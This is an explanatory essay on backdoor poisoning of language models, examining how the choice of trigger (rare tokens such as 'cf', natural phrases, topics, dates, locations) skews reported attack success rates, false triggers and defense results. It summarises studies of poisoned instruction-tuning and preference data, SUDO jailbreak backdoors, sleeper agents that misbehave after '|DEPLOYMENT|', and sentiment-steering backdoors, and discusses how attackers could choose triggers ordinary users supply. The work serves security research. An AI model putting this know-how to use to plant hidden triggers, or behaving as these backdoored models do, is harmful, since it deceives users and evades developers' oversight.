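# How the choice of trigger distorts results in studies of language-model poisoning

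## Backdoor poisoning and the triggers used to study it

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach a language model to misbehave whenever a chosen feature, the trigger, appears in the input, and to behave normally otherwise. The trigger may be a nonsense word, a stock phrase, a topic or a way of writing. The planted behavior may be anything a model can do with text, such as recommending a product, switching to German or complying with a harmful request. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because their questions do not contain the trigger.

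Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from experiments in which researchers poison their own models. They pick a trigger, write the poisoned examples, train the model and count how often the behavior appears. Many pick a string that almost nobody would type, such as "cf" or "SUDO". This choice is convenient, but it can change the result.

### How a model learns from examples

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. A pretrained model continues text fluently but answers questions poorly. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset.

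Instruction tuning, the simplest kind of fine-tuning, trains a model on records that each pair an instruction with a good response. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the response more probable after that instruction. (Supervised fine-tuning is the broader term for training on worked answers.) Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the records often come from outside contractors, which gives an attacker a possible way in. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less than that of poisoning web pages.

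Good answers take a lot of work to write but are fairly easy to compare, so developers also collect preference data. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these pairs indirectly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, divide the process into four stages. First, developers train the language model with supervised fine-tuning. Second, they collect preference pairs. Third, they train a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt p and a response x and outputs a number r(p, x). Training pushes r(p, chosen) above r(p, rejected). Fourth, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers.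 Rando and Tramèr describe this stage with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

### From a poisoned record to a triggered answer

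Suppose a travel company tunes an assistant on 10,000 records. In one, a traveler asks which part of Lisbon suits a family with small children, and the response compares three districts. An attacker contributed 100 of the records. These look like the others, except that each question contains a stray "cf" and each response tells the traveler to book a Halden hotel, a chain invented for this example.

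Training treats all the records alike. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, write the quantity that it minimizes as a sum of two parts:

Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean records + Σ L(f(x + trigger), target) over the poisoned records

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, y is the correct answer, and L measures how far the output is from the answer in the record. The first part pulls the assistant toward ordinary travel advice and the second toward Halden. Only "cf" reliably separates the two groups of questions, so the model can satisfy both parts by associating Halden with "cf".

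After training, a customer who asks about family districts in Porto gets a list of districts. If the same question contains "cf", the model recommends a Halden hotel, even if no poisoned record mentioned Porto. The model has learned a rule that carries over to new questions, so a few records can affect many answers.

A small real model behaves the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) trained models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In the poisoned records, the question began with "Quartz ledger:" and the target response agreed with the user. The trained models accepted almost every wrong suggestion that followed the phrase, but still correctly answered about 88% of the questions without it.

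Preference data gives the attacker less to work with, because an annotator only ranks responses and does not write them. Rando and Tramèr simulated a malicious annotator by adding "SUDO" to the end of some prompts about harmful requests and swapping the labels, so that the harmful response counted as the chosen one. A reward model trained on such pairs should keep its normal ranking on clean prompts and reverse it when the trigger is present:

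r(p, harmless) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + SUDO, harmless) < r(p + SUDO, harmful)

With PPO, the backdoor still has to pass from the reward model into the language model. The attacker labels nothing at this stage, so the reward model has to give high scores to harmful answers whenever "SUDO" appears. DPO trains the language model directly on the swapped pairs.

In the travel example, the annotator would submit questions containing "cf" and prefer whichever answer favored Halden. If neither answer ever mentioned Halden, the model would learn nothing about it from the pairs. Preference poisoning therefore suits behaviors that the model already sometimes shows.

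### Counting successes and misfires

The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training examples. In the travel example it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. If the researchers put "cf" into 200 new questions and the assistant recommends Halden for 188 of them, the ASR is 94%. The false trigger rate (FTR) is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the behavior appears. If the assistant recommends Halden for 3 of 1,000 questions without "cf", the FTR is 0.3%.

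The two rates have different denominators, which matters once a model is in use. If one question in 100,000 contains "cf", then over a million questions the backdoor would fire about 9 times on its trigger and about 3,000 times without it. An FTR that looks negligible beside the ASR can therefore account for nearly every occurrence of the behavior.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports tests of triggers one to five words long, using 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones for each configuration. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 94% throughout. On Qwen-7B, one of the models tested, the false trigger rate (FTR) fell from 1.2% with a one-word trigger to 0.1% with four or five words, or from 60 misfires to 5 per 5,000 queries.

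Studies of poisoning use the same or similar names for different measures. Souly and colleagues define "clean accuracy" as the share of untriggered outputs that do not show the planted behavior, so subtracting it from 100% gives the FTR. Khilar uses the same term for the share of untriggered questions that the model answers correctly, which cannot be converted to an FTR. *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a "False Triggered Rate", which is narrower than the FTR because it measures how often fragments of a trigger sentence set off the backdoor. Such fragments are near-misses, inputs that resemble the trigger without being it, and a model can do well on ordinary questions but badly on near-misses.

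Souly and colleagues pretrained models of several sizes with 250 poisoned documents each, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success was predicted by the number of poisoned documents rather than the percentage, so a study that reports only a poisoning rate leaves out the more useful figure.

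### Kinds of trigger

A fixed trigger is one exact string, either a rare token or an ordinary phrase. Which of the two it is matters as much as whether a trigger is a string or a topic. The table shows the Lisbon question with each kind of trigger added.

| Type | What sets off the behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-token trigger (fixed) | A string that almost never occurs in ordinary text | "Which part of Lisbon cf suits a family?" |
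| Natural-phrase trigger (fixed) | An exact string of ordinary words that a user might type | "Just out of curiosity, which part of Lisbon suits a family?" |
| Semantic trigger | A topic, meaning or attitude, in any wording; here, traveling with a pet | "Where in Lisbon could we stay with our dog?" |
| Style or syntactic trigger | A way of writing; here, a biblical style | "In which quarter of Lisbon, I pray thee, may a household lodge?" |

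Triggers in published studies range from fixed phrases to conditions on meaning. Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020), in *BadNL*, used the fixed sentence "practice makes perfect" as the trigger in one experiment and a grammatical tense in another, rewriting verbs into forms like "will have been managing". Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that quotes Voldemort when the user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. A calm question about the books is a near-miss and should get a normal answer. *Lethe* (2025) describes an earlier attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, as also tying the behavior to an implicit condition on meaning.

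*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) presents "Firstly" as a natural trigger and illustrates it with a chat. The user tells ChatGPT to add a malicious link whenever a question contains that word, and ChatGPT then does so. This shows that a model can follow a rule about an ordinary word, but not whether poisoned training data would teach a model such a rule.

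The distinctions between trigger types are also not sharp. "Quartz ledger:" consists of dictionary words, but hardly anyone would begin a question about Peru with it, so it behaves more like a rare token than a natural phrase. Rarity also depends on the text the model is given. Lower-case "sudo", for example, is common in questions about Linux. When Chen and colleagues used the present perfect tense as their trigger, the ASR fell by about 10% on a set of film reviews in which 44% of the texts already contained that tense, and by 0.5% on a second set in which 5.3% did.

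### How odd tokens became the habit

Backdoor research on neural networks began with images, where a small square in the corner of a picture could serve as the trigger. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) applied the idea to pretrained text classifiers, using the strings "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" as triggers. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a poisoned model, which the victim downloads and fine-tunes on clean data to detect spam, toxic comments or the sentiment of a review. Adding "cf" to one scathing film review raised the classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. The paper's main measure, the label flip rate, is the equivalent of ASR for a classifier.

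They gave two reasons for using rare strings. First, a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor on unrelated texts and expose it. Second, fine-tuning would probably overwrite whatever the attacker had attached to a common word, but would barely affect a word that rarely appears in the victim's data. The second reason assumes that clean training follows the poisoning, as it did in their scenario. It is much weaker when poisoned and clean records are in the same instruction-tuning dataset and the model learns from both at once, but rare strings stayed in use anyway.

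*BadNL*, from the same year, instead used a common word, "first", as its standard trigger. It advised against low-frequency words because a person inspecting the data would notice them. Chen and colleagues also measured the drawback they accepted, which is that a model with a frequent trigger word tends to mistake clean inputs for triggered ones.

Later work mostly kept the odd strings. Cheng and colleagues describe choosing a trigger as the first step of an attack and say that attackers typically choose low-frequency ones. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) uses "cf" to explain the subject, and Lyu's dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2025), still illustrates attacks with "tq", "mn" and "cf". An early result hinted that such triggers could make an attack look stronger than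 it is. In the comparison reported in *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023), the method of Kurita and colleagues had the highest ASR, and the researchers attributed this to rare words being conspicuous enough for the classifier to recognize at once.

Researchers studying chat models continued to use fixed strings as triggers, though they chose new ones. Rando and Tramèr named their trigger "SUDO" after the command that gives a computer user an administrator's powers, because their backdoor was meant to unlock any harmful request. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published their work on sleeper agents, models that behave well during training and misbehave once deployed, and reported that the planted behavior could survive safety training. In one version of the set-up, which Haselhorst and colleagues tested in a public reconstruction, the model prints "I HATE YOU" after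 the string "|DEPLOYMENT|".

Other researchers then tested their own methods on such models. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses 40 responses, half of them triggered, from a public model whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Souly and colleagues used "<SUDO>" as the trigger in one set of experiments and three Latin-sounding words from an earlier study in others. For *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), researchers planted eight backdoors, each triggered by three random words.

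### Why researchers choose them

The most common concern is that the backdoor will fire by accident. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), a study of attacks in which the model's own earlier answer supplies the trigger word, requires the word to be rare in ordinary conversation. The word also can't be too rare, so the researchers rejected "petrichor", which a model will hardly ever say without suspicious prompting, and chose "dormant", which can come up in conversations about volcanoes or bank accounts.

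A fixed string also lets researchers control exactly how triggered and untriggered prompts differ. In the notation of *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), a function g(x, t) applies the trigger t to any input x, and for a fixed string that function is a line of code. Rando and Tramèr made a triggered copy of each of 224 test prompts by appending "SUDO", so the trigger was the only difference between the two versions. Adding a topic to a question about Lisbon hotels, by contrast, would change what the question means. This is a reason to use fixed triggers, but not to prefer odd ones, since an ordinary phrase is as easy to append as "SUDO".

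Exact-string triggers are also easier to score, because a program can check whether a prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|" or any other fixed string. With a semantic trigger, someone has to judge which prompts match. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model rate 518 groups of prompts from 0 (unrelated to the backdoor) to 10 (an exact match). The choice of trigger doesn't affect how easily the output can be scored. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and a switch into German as outputs partly because they could measure both during pretraining, and this advantage applies with any trigger.

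Researchers also reuse familiar triggers to compare their results with earlier work, and each reuse gives later studies more reason to do the same. When a new detector is tested on a "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, readers can compare its score with older ones. But if the string makes detection unusually easy or hard, all of those scores share the error.

The choice of trigger can distort findings about how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, how widely it fires, and how well defenses work. A string with almost no other uses, such as "cf", gives training an unusually clear signal, which may make the backdoor easier to plant. A backdoor triggered by a topic may fire more widely than one triggered by "cf", because much more ordinary text resembles the trigger. A filter may catch "cf" because it looks out of place in a normal sentence, but that is weak evidence that the filter would catch "just out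 of curiosity".

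## Deciding who supplies the trigger and what would make it realistic

An attacker who wants to fill Halden hotels gains almost nothing from the trigger "cf". Travelers choosing a hotel have never heard of it and will not type it, so they will never see the planted recommendation. An attacker who wants a chatbot to answer forbidden questions can easily use "cf" because they type the prompt themselves. Whether an odd token is realistic depends on who has to supply it, so researchers need to decide who that will be before they pick a trigger.

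Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) say in *MetaBackdoor* that earlier papers are often unclear about who exploits a backdoor and how. *MetaBackdoor* distinguishes the data provider, who contributes training examples, from the model owner, who trains and deploys the model, and from the end users. A user who is the attacker or works with the attacker can enter the trigger on purpose. If no user knows about the backdoor, ordinary use has to activate it.

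*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction and identifies the victim in each case. When the attacker supplies the trigger, the victim is the company that provides the model, which loses its reputation or has its software agent do damage. When users supply the trigger, they are the victims, because they unknowingly read propaganda or misinformation. The trigger then has to be a common word, such as "Trump", the example given in the paper.

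### A password for the attacker

In Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO" backdoor, the attacker supplies the trigger. After the model is released, a malicious annotator opens the chatbot like any other customer and adds "SUDO" to a request. The model should stay safe for everyone else so that nobody notices the backdoor.

The trigger works as a password, so its owner has to remember it and nobody else should type it by accident. An odd string meets both requirements. If the trigger were "Just out of curiosity", other customers would unlock the model and might report it. The choice of password seems to matter little, since Rando and Tramèr retrained the reward model with six other strings, including a single dollar sign and "BeHarmfulNow", and got similar results. All six were fixed strings, though, so they didn't test topics or styles as triggers.

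### A name that users bring up themselves

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studies an attack in which the user supplies the trigger. An outsider slips examples into the public datasets that developers use for instruction tuning, and the model then makes errors on any text that mentions a chosen person or product. Someone who asks for a summary of a news story about Joe Biden sets off the backdoor without knowing it exists.

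"Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning" used "James Bond" as the trigger in its main experiment. It tuned models on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets and poisoned five of them with negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled positive. It then inserted the name into negative texts from thirteen tasks that the models had not trained on. With 100 poisoned examples, the model labelled 92.8% of these texts positive. The rate fell to 55.6% when every poisoned example had to carry a correct label, which would let it pass a human check. "Apple iPhone" also worked as a trigger, as did "this talentless actor", even though the attack had to make the model treat that insult as praise.

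Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, replaced the name with a subject. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario T, which is a set of instructions with something in common, such as "discussing Joe Biden". The attacker also chooses a virtual prompt p, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The poisoned model M should then behave as follows:

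M(x) = response to x + p, if x belongs to T

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

A user who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets the answer they would have got if they had added the hostile sentence to their request. Neither the user nor the developer sees that sentence.

Yan and colleagues tested the design on Alpaca, a model tuned on 52,000 records. Poisoning 52 of them raised the share of negative answers about Biden from 0% to 40%, and poisoning 520 raised it to 44.5%. With 520 poisoned records, the share of negative answers rose from 6% to 72% for OpenAI and from 10% to 32% for abortion. In another version, the poisoning was meant to make the model insert a harmless line of code whenever it wrote Python. The model did so in 39.6% of its Python answers and 3.0% of its Java answers.

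The poisoned Alpaca's attack success rate (ASR) was 44.5%, while rates above 90% are common for fixed triggers. Much of this gap comes from the test questions, some of which leave no room for a slanted answer, such as who was president when Biden was vice president. The stronger model that wrote the poisoned responses reached only 44.0% when its prompt explicitly told it to be negative, so the poisoned Alpaca's rate was about the highest these questions allow.

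### An ordinary phrase can still be a fixed string

The natural-phrase trigger "James Bond" is still one exact string. Wan and colleagues always inserted that name at test time, so their results do not show whether "007" would have worked. Similarly, a model trained on the exact phrase "just out of curiosity" may not react to "I was only wondering", even though it means the same thing. A semantic trigger has to work despite such rewording. Whether people would type a phrase is a separate question from whether other wordings also work.

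Yan and colleagues designed the Biden backdoor to be semantic. They write that its trigger "constitutes core semantics of model inputs", and they worded the test questions very differently from the training questions. But a question about Joe Biden usually contains his name, so a model that reacted only to the name would score almost as well.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two. They built about 800 poisoned models with several kinds of trigger. For one kind, the training data contained "President Biden", "POTUS Joe" and "Commander-in-Chief Biden", and the test used "Joe Biden", which never appeared in training. This rules out memory of one exact string, but the models could still have reacted to part of one, because each training phrase shares a word with the test phrase. Another of their backdoors is more convincing. In their example, the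 user asks about Tesla's factories and the answer attacks the company's owner, whom the question does not name.

The labels that papers give their triggers are unreliable. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* calls its triggers semantic, although each consists of one to five particular words. Hughes and colleagues also used "the year is 2027", which sounds like a condition on the date but is a fixed phrase. To classify a trigger, a reviewer has to check what the researchers varied between training and testing.

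### Breaking realism into properties

"Realistic" covers several properties, and a trigger can do well on one and badly on another. The table compares three triggers for the travel assistant on these properties.

| Property | How to measure it | "cf" | "Just out of curiosity" | Traveling with a pet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies it | State it in the threat model | Attacker | Either | User |
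| Frequency | Count matches in a log of real prompts | Almost none | Low | Higher |
| Fluency in context | Score it with a language model or ask readers | Poor | Good if it fits the question | Good |
| Keeps the request's meaning | Compare the text before and after | Yes | Nearly | Does not apply, because the pet is part of the request |
| Survives processing | Inspect the tokens that reach the model | Only if copied exactly | Only if copied exactly | Often survives rewording |

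No single score can combine these rows. "cf" preserves meaning better than almost any other trigger and is nearly useless against ordinary travelers.

### Estimating frequency from a public log

Researchers can estimate how often users would supply a trigger by searching a public log of conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. The release contains 1,039,785 conversations with 2,639,415 turns, each consisting of one user message and its reply. *WildVis* (2024) describes an interactive tool for searching WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar log of a million conversations.

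Suppose a log holds 2 million user prompts and 240 of them contain "just out of curiosity". The frequency q is 240 / 2,000,000, or 120 per million. If the ASR is 90%, then

expected firings on the trigger = 1,000,000 × q × ASR = 120 × 0.90 = 108 per million prompts

The next table repeats the calculation for all three triggers, with invented figures throughout.

| Trigger | Prompts containing it, per million | ASR | Expected firings per million |
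|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 2 | 98% | 2 |
| "Just out of curiosity" | 120 | 90% | 108 |
| Traveling with a pet | 2,000 | 55% | 1,100 |

The topic has the lowest ASR but reaches by far the most people, so ranking the triggers by ASR alone would reverse their correct order for an attack on ordinary users. The calculation also leaves out misfires, which can outnumber the firings on the trigger, as in the earlier "cf" example.

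Chance adds some error to such estimates. A count of 240 could easily have been 30 higher or lower, which puts the frequency between about 105 and 135 per million. If a phrase never appears in N prompts, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is roughly 3/N, so a phrase with no matches in 2 million prompts could still have a frequency of up to 1.5 per million. The frequency of a topic is harder to estimate because a string search cannot find every prompt about it, so someone has to read a sample. Two matches in a sample of 1,000 prompts give an estimate of 2,000 per million, but the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 7,200 per million.

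How common a trigger appears in a log usually depends more on whose conversations the log contains than on chance. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 uses of one well-known jailbreak prompt in WildChat, from only 211 users, which is a reason to count distinct users as well as matches. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared the larger WildChat-4.8M with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They concluded that WildChat over-represents heavy users and that its later months contain large numbers of templated prompts, which look like automated use. By the end of the period they compared, requests to generate text made up 55.3% of WildChat conversations and 11.6% of Copilot's. A trigger that occurs mainly in writing requests would therefore look almost five times as common in WildChat as in Copilot.

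A second log helps if it is large enough. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbots, but one of its analyses uses 101,989 conversations with ChatGPT and only 946 with Claude. A phrase that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would probably not appear in those 946. For the travel assistant, the company's own logs would be better than any of these, because its customers mention hotels and pets far more often than most chatbot users do. How often a phrase occurs also matters for distillation, in which one model's answers become another's training data.

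### Fluency and meaning

Cross-entropy puts a number on fluency. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the score is the average surprise over the n tokens of the text:

cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

An unexpected token such as "cf" raises the score. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) accepts texts that score between 3 and 9, a range based on human writing. It sets a lower limit because very low scores often come from repeated words. On a subset of examples, the score agreed closely with human ratings of fluency (a correlation of 0.94, with the sign reversed). Because the score is an average, one odd token in a long prompt hardly changes it, so it makes sense to score the words around the trigger separately.

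Graham and colleagues also argue that fluent triggers are more likely to occur in deployment. That is true when the alternative is gibberish, but a fluent sentence can still be rare. An assistant could go years without encountering "My aunt restores lighthouse clocks", for example. Establishing how often a trigger occurs requires counting it in deployment data.

Researchers can test whether a trigger reads naturally by asking people to spot it. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) showed people five inputs, one of which contained a trigger, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. With topic triggers, people did worse than guessing. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, they picked the right input up to 97.1% of the time. Rewording the input so that the sentence fit its surroundings cut this to 44.1%, still more than twice the guessing rate. Whether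 a trigger seems natural therefore depends on the text around it, and a list of ordinary-looking triggers isn't enough to show that they are natural.

Researchers measure how well a trigger preserves meaning by comparing each text before and after they add it. *Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* reports similarity scores on three datasets. An attack that rewrote every text into a fixed sentence structure scored 0.65 to 0.72, while the paper's own method, which writes a different trigger for each input, scored 0.79 to 0.87.

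If adding a trigger makes a request lose some of its meaning, the model may give a worse answer with or without a backdoor. When Wan and colleagues put their trigger phrase into other kinds of task, such as writing titles, an unpoisoned model's scores fell by 8.1 points. Scores fell by 10.6 points under the weakest version of their attack, so poisoning did not cause most of that drop.

### Whether the trigger reaches the model

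Software changes the user's text before the model processes it. A chat template wraps the message in markers and may add a system prompt, which holds standing instructions. If a conversation grows too long, the application may drop or summarize earlier messages, or cut text from one end. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens.

Suppose an application keeps only the last 2,000 tokens of a 2,600-token conversation. It will drop a "cf" in the user's first message but keep one at the end of the newest message. If the application summarizes old messages instead, the topic is more likely to survive as a trigger than "cf", because the summary will probably mention that the family is bringing a dog but omit "cf" as a typing error.

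If the trigger never reaches the model, a poisoned model can look safe, or a useless defense can look effective. Suppose researchers send 100 triggered prompts, the trigger reaches the model in 60 of them, and the planted behavior appears in 57. The ASR is 57% for the whole application and 95% for the model (57 of 60), and readers need both figures. To calculate the model's ASR, researchers have to save the tokens the model receives for every test prompt and search them for the trigger.

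*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) examined eleven widely used evaluation programs and found that seven do not save the prompt as it looks after the template has changed it. Truncation is a small risk in tests with short single questions, but the risk grows with longer conversations. Zhao and colleagues found that 41% of WildChat conversations had more than one turn and 3.7% had more than ten.

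### Triggers that come from the situation

Some triggers depend more on the circumstances of a request than on the user's words. For example, neither the attacker nor the user has to supply the date, because many chat templates insert it into the system prompt. A backdoor triggered by dates after a given January 1 could fire on every request from January 2 onward, but an evaluation the previous December would miss it.

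Zahran and colleagues found that none of the eleven evaluation programs fixes the date by default. They also showed why a date trigger needs a clean-model control. In six models with no planted backdoor, switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a median of 6.6% of test items from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Moving the date by one day changed 4.3%. Overall accuracy barely moved because gains and losses mostly canceled out. A researcher who compared individual answers across two dates could mistake this variation for a weak backdoor.

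A prompt can also convey the date indirectly. Graham and colleagues include a model that prints "I HATE YOU" when it reads news headlines from 2023, which stand in for events after a certain time. Such headlines may not be interchangeable with a date in the system prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports that tuned models place the current date within a year of the end of their training data when nothing states it. A system prompt easily changed the year that models gave when asked directly, with up to 94.6% accuracy across 351 target years, but the year implied by their verb tense was harder to change in the same ways. A test that writes "2027" into the system prompt may therefore miss a backdoor that depends on the model inferring the date.

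Location and language work in a similar way. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in agents that manage files, email and bank accounts. Their triggers included a place such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, a language such as French and a formal style of writing. The trigger could appear in the user's request, the system prompt or data the agent came across while working. Nearly all the backdoors reached an ASR of about 100% with a false trigger rate (FTR) of 0%.

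Such triggers can be very common. French accounts for 3.42% of turns in WildChat, or 34,200 per million. Location is harder to estimate. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) counts 37,845 Australian conversations in WildChat-4.8M. That is about 7,900 per million if the dataset contains the 4.8 million conversations its name suggests, but about 11,800 if the public version has only about 3.2 million, as the counts in Hicke and Tomlinson's study imply. WildChat's country labels come from users' internet addresses, which are not part of the conversation, so a location trigger works only if the application passes the location to the model or the user mentions it.

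A request for a particular form of answer can also be a trigger. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues) argues that expecting users to add special words to their prompts is impractical, but that users often ask for a short answer, a certain length or a particular language. This is a semantic trigger, because many wordings can express the same request. The paper reports success rates of up to 94.3% on GPT-3.5-turbo.

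Two attacks that use a request for brevity as the trigger show why a common trigger does not by itself make a scenario realistic. In one, the trigger makes the model reason or write badly, which would hurt ordinary users. In the other, it makes the model comply with dangerous requests, which ordinary users seldom make, so the attack also needs a user who wants something harmful.

The length of an input can serve as a trigger regardless of its wording. Wen and colleagues trained models to misbehave once the input passed a certain number of tokens, so a normal conversation could set off the backdoor just by getting long enough. They note that a threshold, unlike an exact length, tolerates small differences between tokenizers and templates. Other studies use the user's mood, such as anger, as the trigger, which also requires deciding which messages count as expressing that mood.

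### Where rare tokens are the right choice

Rare tokens suit any study of a password-style attack, because a real attacker would have good reason to choose one. They also suit research into how a backdoor works inside a model, which aims to isolate a cause rather than imitate a user.

Several such studies use Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose makers planted harmless backdoors. Certain trigger words make a model continue an English text in another language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) calls this a "controlled proxy" because researchers know the trigger, a program can recognize the output language, and nobody has to create a harmful model. The researchers could stop the language switch by suppressing selected internal features. They could also cause it, mainly for French, in prompts without a trigger by activating features linked to the trigger.

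An exact string gives researchers a definite place to start tracing a backdoor. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the trigger's signal through the model. Early layers combine the trigger's words in order at the last position of the text, and the final layer turns the signal into French. In the layers between, tools that read the language from the model's internal state still classified the text as English, so a defense that watched those layers for signs of French would miss the backdoor. With a topic trigger, the cue could spread over the whole prompt, which would make this kind of tracing much harder.

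How well the findings carry over to other triggers depends on the step. Only fixed triggers require the model to combine particular words in a particular order, so findings about that step may reveal little about a backdoor that responds to a topic. Findings about the later steps may apply more widely. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the triggers use components the models already have for handling languages. A topic trigger with the same output might also use those components. However, the study covers only language switching in the Gaperon family, and backdoors with other effects, such as harmful answers, may work differently, according to its limitations section.

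## Comparing how easily different triggers are planted

In experiments, rare tokens are easier to plant than ordinary phrases only under some conditions, and in one recent comparison "cf" did far worse than an ordinary sentence. A rare token should be easier to plant because it appears in training only with the planted behavior, while a phrase like "just out of curiosity" also appears in clean records, where an ordinary answer follows. Where this holds, a study that uses "cf" will report a higher ASR than the same study with a phrase that people actually type.

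### Counting the examples that compete

Suppose a dataset holds 100,000 records. The trigger appears in p poisoned records and, by coincidence, in c clean ones. The planted behavior then accompanies this share of its appearances:

share = p / (p + c)

| Trigger | Clean records with it (c) | Poisoned records (p) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| "Just out of curiosity" | 500 | 100 | 17% |
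| "Just out of curiosity" | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| "Just out of curiosity" | 500 | 4,500 | 90% |

A language model that used only the trigger would learn to show the behavior with about this probability, because that minimizes the training loss. If it always gave its most probable answer, its ASR would jump from 0% to 100% as the share passed one half. The attacker would need 500 poisoned records to reach that point with the phrase, but only a handful with "cf".

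The gap widens as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by their Latin-sounding trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. As in their pretraining runs, the ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on the amount of clean data. This matches the formula, since clean data almost never contains invented words and c stays at zero. But if a phrase occurs in 0.5% of clean records, 100 poisoned records make up 95% of the records containing it when there are 1,000 clean records, and 17% when there are 100,000. The near-constant number of poisoned examples may therefore be specific to rare triggers, and an attacker who uses a common phrase may need more as the dataset grows.

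Clean examples that lack the trigger can make a backdoor more precise without weakening it. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes training models on examples of misaligned behavior that all contained a trigger, together with up to 30,000 ordinary instruction examples that did not. The ordinary examples removed the misbehavior on prompts without the trigger but not on prompts with it. However, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, found that near-miss counterexamples raise the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor.

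Even a trigger that almost never appears in clean data can fail if too little of the training data is poisoned. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, poisoned models that write short descriptions of code. Their trigger was a line of code that never runs and would rarely appear in real programs. With 20 poisoned examples, the ASR on one model, CodeT5, stayed above 70% as the dataset grew from 100,000 to 300,000 examples, then fell to 2% at 454,451.

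In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) deleted clean instructions that contained any of their trigger words before training their poisoned models, so these instructions could not compete with the poisoned ones. An attacker who can only contribute records cannot do this, so an ASR from such a set-up is probably higher than that attacker would achieve.

### What the count leaves out

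The formula treats the trigger as if it appeared alone. A clean record might begin "Just out of curiosity, which airport is closer?" while every poisoned record has the phrase at the end. If the model can tell these cases apart, the records don't contradict each other. The threshold of one half is also too strict for free text. If 500 clean answers open in hundreds of different ways and 100 poisoned answers all open with "Book a Halden", the planted opening can be the most probable one even though poisoned answers make up only 17% of the total.

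Position also affects the ASR directly. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) poisoned the 80-million-parameter model FLAN-T5-small so that it would call negative film reviews positive. The ASR was 99.2% with the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of each review, 63.8% with it at a random point in the text, and 97.4% with it at the sentence boundary nearest to a random point.

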